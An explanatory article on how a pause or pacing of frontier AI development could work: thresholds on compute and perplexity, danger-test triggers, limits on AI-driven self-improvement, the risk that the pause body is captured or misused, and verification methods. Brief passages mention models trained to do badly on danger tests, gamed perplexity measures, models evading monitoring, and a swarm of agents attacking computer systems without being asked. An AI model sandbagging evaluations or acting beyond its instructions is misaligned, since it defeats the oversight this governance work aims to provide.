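# Pausing frontier AI development: how a pause would work and how to keep the body that controls it from being corrupted

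## What is a pause on frontier AI, and why must someone hold the power to impose it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A pause on frontier AI would halt development of AI above a stated limit, for a limited or open-ended time. Supporters argue that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that researchers and lawmakers need time to catch up. Opponents answer that a pause would delay large benefits, or hand the lead to whoever refused to stop. The idea became widely known in March 2023 and came back in September 2026, when the heads of rival AI companies called for restraint, as Martin recounts in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

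### Where someone could stop development

To build a frontier model, a company first collects text, pictures and other data from across the internet, then cleans and filters it. The model is a network of connections, and the strengths of those connections are called weights. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. In post-training, the company refines the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Engineers then add a chat window, filters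 and other software, and the company deploys the system to its own staff, customers or both. The company keeps updating the system after that, usually without a new round of pre-training.

A government could step in at any of these points by restricting the supply of chips, forbidding large training runs, forbidding further training of existing models, or blocking a release. Pre-training is the obvious target because it needs so much hardware, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as particularly sensitive to policies that affect access to computing power. But restricting pre-training now gives a government less control over AI progress. The same experts found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. A rule against big pre-training runs would leave both routes open,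 which is one reason a compute threshold (a limit set by the number of calculations used to train a model) is hard to set well.

Blocking a model's release still leaves the company free to use it internally, where outsiders see least. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, attributed the recent acceleration in AI mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, so he has inside knowledge of this. If he is right, an unreleased model can still speed up the development of its successor. And once a company has published a model's weights, an order to withdraw it comes too late, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

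### Four demands that people confuse

Much of the argument about pausing AI is between people who have different measures in mind. Four are common.

| Demand | What stops | What continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt to training | Building models above the limit | Use and sale of existing models; research below the limit |
| Halt to release | Offering a new model to the public | Training it, and using it inside the company |
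| Pacing | Nothing outright | Development, at a slower rate and with more checks |
| Ban | Building a whole class of AI, with no end date | AI outside that class |

Strictly speaking, only a halt to training is a pause. The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for one. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed instead that the state be able to block or reverse a model's release if the model failed safety standards. Pacing means slowing the advance of AI capabilities without halting development. Amodei defined it as making sure that companies take adequate time to align their models (get them to pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable"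 and argued for slowing down.

The difference between a pause and a ban can be small. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a second statement, with more than 134,000 signatures, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe. Because it could be lifted if those very demanding conditions were met, it could also be described as a pause.

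Politicians also confuse a slowdown with a moratorium. Amodei called for a slower rate of advance, not a moratorium, but Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied that the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

### The letter of 2023 and the debate that followed

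The open letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute stressed that it did not want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

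Seven months later, Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) noted that no pause had followed. Some people who shared the signers' fears thought the request far too small. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a TIME article, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he declined to sign the letter and demanded an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs.

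In September 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, records that they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. Nobody volunteered to defend the simple six-month pause proposed in the letter. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause might change nothing. It might also do harm through what participants called compute overhang. Chips keep improving during a pause, and when it ends every company rushes to use them at once, so AI advances in a sudden jump instead of gradually.

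The participants' alternatives differed mainly in when the pause would start and what would end it. One group wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have advanced models to experiment on. David Manheim preferred to pause until governments had built an agency that could examine frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines medicines. Rob Bensinger argued for a total stop. Nora Belrose opposed any pause, predicting that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model and that less careful researchers would move to countries that had not paused.

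Manheim thought most of these disagreements were about predictions rather than values: people opposed pausing if they expected alignment to go well and supported it if they didn't. If so, evidence should change their minds, and on timing it has changed the mind of at least one prominent figure. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but that they can learn a lot from the models of 2026. This is an argument for using extra time now, but it leaves open whether a slowdown would provide enough of it.

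### Why one developer stopping alone achieves little

Suppose that companies A and B work in one country and company C in another. At their present speeds, A will build a dangerously capable model in 12 months, B in 18 and C in 24. If A becomes alarmed and stops for two years, its pause delays the first such model by only six months, because B, which chose not to stop, builds one in month 18.

If the first country's government stops both A and B for two years, C arrives in month 24 and the gain is 12 months. Only if all three stop does the world get the full 24. In general, the delay is the length of the pause or the lead over the nearest developer outside it, whichever is shorter:

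delay = min(length of pause, lead over the nearest non-participant)

A leading developer that pauses alone can still use its lead to work on safety. Alexander pointed out that the leading laboratory could do this without anyone's permission, and that if the West were two years ahead of China, it could pause for just under two years and still finish first. But nobody knows precisely how large a lead is, or how close the danger is. The companies most likely to pause voluntarily are also the ones that care most about safety, so companies that care less take the lead.

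The example assumes that B and C advance at their own speed whatever A does. In 2023 Alexander observed that China had so far mostly copied American advances. One way of copying is distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that distillation spreads abilities quickly but cannot directly surpass the best existing model. To the extent that followers depend on the leader in this way, a leader who stops also slows them, so a lone pause gains more time than the formula gives, though it is hard to say how much more.

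The incentives are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. A, B and C might all prefer that everyone stop, but each would keep going if it doubted the others. Governments reason the same way. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", and the Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times thought that both American camps, the one for slowing down and the one against stopping, wanted to contain China. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

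A country can negotiate a mutual pause and sign only if enough others do, so the weakness of a unilateral pause is not an objection to every kind of pause. Opponents often treat it as one. Alexander satirizes this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing an agreement between America and China and the opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause unilaterally.

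A mutual pause, however, needs things that a unilateral one does not. Leicht lists a common standard for what counts as slower development, a way to check that companies meet it, and a government to make the agreement law so that nobody defects, since a single major developer outside it would leave almost as much risk as before. Competition law may forbid companies from making such an agreement among themselves. Somebody also has to decide when the pause ends. In March 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball asked pause advocates what objective the world would have to meet before a pause could end, and who would decide whether the world had met it. Society Speaks' *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reproduces his questions.

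### The pause power and three ways it can fail

The pause power is the authority to order, extend, relax or end a pause and to grant exemptions from it. The pause body is the institution that holds this power, which could be an agency, a treaty organisation, a court or an assembly. The signers of the 2023 letter did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make such decisions, and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) raised the same concern about Amodei's plan. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was by then winning the race he wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public amid talk of a 30-trillion-dollar market.

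The power to impose a pause is just as valuable when a public body holds it. The body must choose where to set the limit. If it freezes each company at its present level, A legally keeps its six-month lead over B. If it caps everyone at A's level and lets the others catch up, A loses its lead. If it exempts military work, the company with the defence contracts can continue. Each choice has a respectable reason behind it and is worth a fortune to somebody, so officials could present a favour as a judgment about safety. Weakening the body would not solve this problem, because running a pause requires the power to stop the richest companies and the most powerful states.

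Such a body can go wrong in three ways. Capture occurs when its decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it oversees, or of one powerful member. This can happen without bribes. If most of the people who understand frontier models have worked for A, the body may come to see the risks as A sees them. Quintin Pope had a related fear in the 2023 debate, that regulation would concentrate AI in a few large and supposedly safer corporations. Misuse occurs when the lawful holder of the pause power uses it for purposes it was not granted for, as when a president halts B because B's owner paid for a rival's campaign. Paralysis occurs when the body fails to decide in time whether to start, extend or end a pause.

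Writers disagree about which of these to fear most. Belrose thought that an effective treaty would require something close to global tyranny. Alexander found that worry silly, since treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work. The record of past treaties supports Alexander's view, though few of those treaties governed anything worth as much to the parties as frontier AI.

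If the body deadlocks, there is no pause if companies may train until it votes to stop them, but there is a ban nobody voted for if they need its permission first. Alexander cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an agency that kept the public safe by approving almost nothing. New projects did nearly stop, but the example is exaggerated. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and dozens of plants already under way opened in the following two decades.

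Preventing one of these failures can make another more likely. To prevent capture, lawmakers could bar anyone with industry ties from the pause body. But the companies hold most of the knowledge of how the leading models work, and a body without access to it may be unable to judge when to act. To prevent paralysis, lawmakers could let one official order a halt overnight, but a vengeful government would then have to appoint or threaten only that person. To prevent misuse, they could require a supermajority, such as three quarters of the members. On a ten-member body, a halt would then need eight votes, and a company could block one by winning over just three members.

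## What exactly would be stopped, and what would set the pause off?

A law that pauses AI development has to name the activity it stops and the trigger, which is the finding or event that starts the pause. Proposals use different measures: the computing power used in training, a model's results on tests for dangerous abilities, the use of AI in AI research, or how well a model predicts text. An inspector could read some of these off a log, but others depend on someone's opinion, which makes them easier to influence with bribes.

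### Compute thresholds

The fullest draft of a worldwide pause is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the run. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely.

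To see what these numbers mean, convert them into machines. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Training never reaches the maximum, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% of it in their cost estimates. At that rate one chip performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so:

chip-days needed = threshold ÷ (8.6 × 10^19)

The lower threshold comes to about 116 chip-days and the upper one to about 11,600.

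| H100 chips running | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

A frontier company has roughly as many chips as the bottom row shows, so it would reach the ban's threshold within an afternoon. The top row shows 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are the most computing power the draft would let anyone gather outside monitored sites. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could cross the lower threshold in a week without approval, but would need two years to reach the upper one.

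The ban is strict enough to stop anyone from training a new model at the scale of some that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft would let people keep using both. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm.

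A developer might try to split one training run into pieces and report each separately, so the treaty would have to define a run carefully. Better algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If the limit stayed at 10^24 for three years, developers could legally build a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start. To hold ability constant, the pause body would have to cut the limit to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. After a little over four years, the upper threshold would reach the lower one's starting level. The cap of 16 chips would also have to shrink, falling to one chip in two and a half years.

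Those figures assume steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another such invention could make the limit far too high before anyone noticed.

The draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Approved training runs between the two thresholds could use only permitted methods, and narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it, because better algorithms would keep making AI more capable even if chips were limited. I think their reasoning is right, but restricting research would give more discretion to whoever enforces the rules.

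Anyone can compare a training run's compute with the 10^24 threshold, but it takes an expert to decide whether a paper on training methods leads towards superintelligence, and that expert may well have worked for one of the companies. The thresholds can also be changed. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the draft requires only a small number of parties to approve changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

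The draft's other weakness is that it mainly restricts training and does little about models that compute for longer when used. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned of the same gap in laws that several jurisdictions were about to enact or revise. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, a pause has to control its use as well as the training of new models. If Amodei is right about what has driven the recent acceleration, such a model is much closer than it was in 2025.

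MIRI's team does not expect governments to sign the full treaty soon. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries and adding the more burdensome restrictions as political will grows.

### Failed danger tests

A compute threshold stops a large run whether or not the resulting model would be dangerous. The alternative is to let companies train until a model fails a test. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out how this could work:

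1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet set safety thresholds.

Because rivals pause too, a developer can report a dangerous result without simply handing them its lead. The paper describes four versions of the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, share an auditor whose findings bind them all, or pause because the law requires it. The paper singles out antitrust law as an obstacle.

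The scheme depends on good tests. In 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Many such commitments require a company to take certain precautions if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. A company that wants to pass can put little effort into the testing or train the model to do badly on it. A company could even gain by failing if a rival is about to overtake it, because a pause that freezes both companies would protect its lead.

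Officials would also have to decide which tests count, what score is a failure, and which work is "related" enough that other companies must stop it. This trigger comes late, because a model that fails a test already exists, and somebody could steal it or use it inside the company. For this reason, Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a model to fail, arguing that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

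### Limits on AI building AI

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's), a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as wanting federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, which states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by not taking reasonable care.

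The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Amodei wants companies to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. He wants it to draw a line between how companies have used AI for years, such as to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and what a model might one day do, which is build its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

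Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial of a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the choice of 14 days over 60 to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has left open the possibility of a longer wait, and Anthropic separately delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

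The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait per model generation is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that AI by 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by roughly a year to a year and a half.

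Even these figures appear to overstate the delay, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the wait, while researchers can in fact carry on with the previous model. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would multiply it by 2.5. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 2.8 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 18 days. The factor of 2.5 is invented, but the wait causes little delay unless each new model speeds up research much more than the last. A stronger justification for the wait is that it gives people time to examine a new model before it can influence its successor.

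A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the one before. It could also describe work on capabilities as work on efficiency or security. Someone with access to the company's internal records would have to judge whether it was doing either. The agency's power to lengthen the wait matters even more. Amodei's passage gives no upper limit, and an agency that could extend the wait from 60 days to 600 would have something close to the power to impose a pause, though Amodei opposes one.

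### Perplexity as a yardstick

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The measure of capability came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had argued eight days earlier for comparing companies' models by their perplexity (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

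Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Take a text of three tokens (words or parts of words), and suppose the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The cube root of that, since there are three tokens, is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average the model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm, which they call the loss:

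loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

In the example, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures its models' loss on the company's internal source code. Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, which means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that companies set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone.

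Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit still applies when a company finds a better pre-training algorithm, because the algorithm lowers its models' loss without using more chips. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data but objected that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. These gaps are large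 compared with the frontier's recent progress, which Epoch AI put at 14 points a year since September 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index gives o1 nearly the same score as the combined measure does.

Kaplan's next objection was that companies could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to any Z in the test text, and a single zero makes the perplexity infinite, but the model could still be highly capable. Auditors would catch that trick quickly, but they might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual way of splitting text into tokens. It may also be unclear whether a change like that is cheating.

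A limit on pre-training would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Progress would also continue under the limit. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit could at most roughly halve the pace. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the companies would move staff and chips to work the limit didn't cover.

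Companies could meanwhile keep discovering better pre-training methods and save them for when the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want limits on that research as well. They still favour the proposal as a first standard that companies could later tighten, provided that a reasonable third party, which Pachocki did not name, judges compliance. Kaplan would add measures of finished models' capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each addition closes a gap and gives the third party another result to weigh. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

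### Options for pacing within the United States

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, argues that the US government could require pacing almost immediately, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside a company. The government could enforce the pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

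A milder version would limit how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Because safety research is hard to tell from capabilities research, auditors would check that the company published all the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions, rather than try to separate the two. A company that used this share to build better models would then be giving its discoveries to its rivals. Officials would measure capabilities and adjust the percentages. A company could get around the limits by having an affiliate buy its services and use them for AI research, so auditors would need to know who the customers were.

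Alternatively, the law could let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This works like Amodei's waiting period, but the wait is at least three times as long. Lifland and colleagues would use this rule or the division of computing power, but not both.

Lifland and colleagues consider a cap on risk the ideal option. Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company's work posed, and the law would set a maximum, for instance a 1% existential risk per month, which adds up to more than 11% a year. A company could go faster if it had strong evidence of safety, and rivals would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms even if those were ten times less efficient. But the researchers admit that this option is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because the assessments are subjective.

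### Fixed rules or judgement

They would generally start with the simple options and move towards the risk cap as the government became more competent. The risk of corruption is another good reason for that order. Suppose the law forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and developer A wants to use three times as much. An official who wants to help A must change the limit, grant an exemption or falsify a record, and any of these leaves evidence that a journalist or a court could find. If the law instead forbids more than 1% risk a month, the official only has to choose an assessor who sincerely puts A's risk at 0.9% and developer B's at 1.1%. Because nobody has lied, B will struggle to prove that anything improper happened.

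Rules, however, go out of date. Lawmakers could build some updates into the rule, for example by having a compute threshold fall by two thirds every year unless the pause body voted otherwise. That would keep up with average progress but not with another invention on the scale of the transformer. It would also assume a historical rate of progress that AI-assisted research may already have exceeded. So somebody needs the authority to respond to unexpected advances.

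Companies can also lobby over what a rule measures before the law passes. A company that gets unusually good results from few chips would welcome a compute threshold, and one that excels at reinforcement learning would prefer a limit on perplexity. Still, most of the bargaining over a rule happens when it is drafted or revised, while opponents are watching, whereas a risk assessor faces pressure with every new model.

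Amodei's waiting period combines the two approaches, with a fixed minimum that the agency can lengthen but not shorten. The minimum protects well against capture, because an agency friendly to A cannot exempt it from the first 60 days. But a hostile agency could still make B wait a year, so the design protects poorly against misuse. Requiring the same wait for every company would help, but the agency would still choose when to extend it. If it extended the wait for both companies the week after B finished a new model, when A's own wait had just ended, only B would be delayed.

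## How could anyone tell that a pause is being kept, and make it hold?

Before the United States or China stopped its own companies, it would want proof that the other had stopped too. Verification is how the parties to a pause check on one another. This is hard with AI because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country is using its declared chips as it says it is, and that it has no other large collection of chips. Doing only one of these would achieve little, since a country could open every declared data centre to inspectors and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

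Governments could check that a pause is being kept in six largely independent ways. They could use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and their own intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

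### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise following the chips rather than searching for suspicious buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer may be able to spread a training run over many modest data centres, none of which stands out. A count could work like this:

1. Chip makers hand over their production and sales records.
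2. Each country declares how many chips it has and where they are.
3. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody can move chips out unseen.
4. They compare the totals and look for whatever is missing.
5. From then on, they record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its destination.

This requires access but no new technology. However, small errors matter. If the makers have sold ten million chips and inspectors find 99% of them, 100,000 are still missing, enough to fill a large data centre. Scher and colleagues therefore want to trace chips sold before the agreement as well as new ones. They reject the argument that old chips will soon be too small a share of the total to matter, because the danger depends on the number of missing chips, not their share.

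Chips could eventually prove roughly where they are by answering messages from servers in known places and signing each answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Inspectors would need to make far fewer visits, but an owner who extracted the key could have a machine somewhere else answer in the chip's place.

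### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the chips are used. The data centre keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether the register is accurate. They then add up the chip hours in the register and check that the hours unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors would have to account for almost all of a large data centre's computing capacity. A training run reaches the MIRI draft's upper limit after about 11,600 chip-days, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s provides 3 million chip-days a month. An illegal run could use just 0.4% of that capacity, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of it. The required share would be even higher if the owner could spread the run over several months.

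The register would also reveal trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to check it while keeping its contents secret. As a job runs, the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about the data but can later prove that nobody has altered it. The data centre's owner then sends the data to a neutral data centre that the two countries build and guard together. A program there confirms that the data matches the code, tests whether the job was legal, and releases only the verdict.

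Some leading chips already have features that could produce such codes. Otherwise, engineers could fit devices to the network cables. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of focused work. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible.

Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler measure of slowing the connections between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. Text answers to customers would fit through the slow link, but the much larger updates that chips exchange during training would not. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see the owner's code.

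### Hidden sites and the people who know about them

To find undeclared sites, governments would start with satellite images, electricity records and spies. They would also depend on whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposes a secret government project needs protection more than money, so other countries could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

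Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 99% with 500 employees, 39% with 50, and under 10% with 10. Real employees wouldn't act independently, since a government would choose loyal ones and watch them, but staff size would still matter a great deal. AI that can do the work of researchers therefore makes a secret project easier to hide, as well as faster, because the project needs fewer employees.

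Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. It also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Scher proposes letting an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches for AI projects.

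The MIRI draft leaves the decision to inspect a site to an executive council of the United States and China. The council could act only if both countries agreed, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each country could still use its own intelligence agencies, but they usually can't prove what is inside a building they suspect.

### Verifying limits on research

A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because research needs far less equipment. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The MIRI draft would let anyone own up to 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

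A secret team would eventually need a big cluster to test its ideas, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If inspectors monitored all the big clusters, they could review the training code there for methods that nobody had used before. Enforcement would also be helped by the small number of people, only thousands or tens of thousands, who have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though that depends on whether people expect to be caught.

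Scher lists 28 possible ways to check whether a pause is being kept. Whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees would be straightforward to set up. Automated checks of a company's code and of the questions people ask its models look more promising for known developers, but someone would have to prove that the checking program ran every time and that nobody had tricked it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most of the research, because a violator would then need only chips, not experts.

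Some of the 28 would be dangerous if misused. Software that records everything a researcher types could reveal forbidden experiments, but also political dissent.

### Observers inside the companies

Harack and colleagues reach their cautious verdict partly because they assume that states will insist on secrecy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) does not make that assumption. Under its plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use, and could question employees and examine equipment. Since most AI companies already log this information, the inspectors would need few new tools.

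The obvious objection to inspections is that the inspectors would learn how to build better models. AI Frontiers replies that spies can steal those secrets anyway. But Anthropic guards its secrets from outside evaluators, which it would have little reason to do if it believed this.

Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan. They would check that a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trains them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators should work inside the company because it may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and because the risk depends on the company's safeguards as much as on the model. Apollo thinks that tests of finished models could not have caught the summer's Hugging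 Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to.

In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team had six members, and Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company could require the team to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

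Anthropic used a similar right extensively in an assessment that METR published on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that wants to slow the race, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge whether METR drew the right conclusions.

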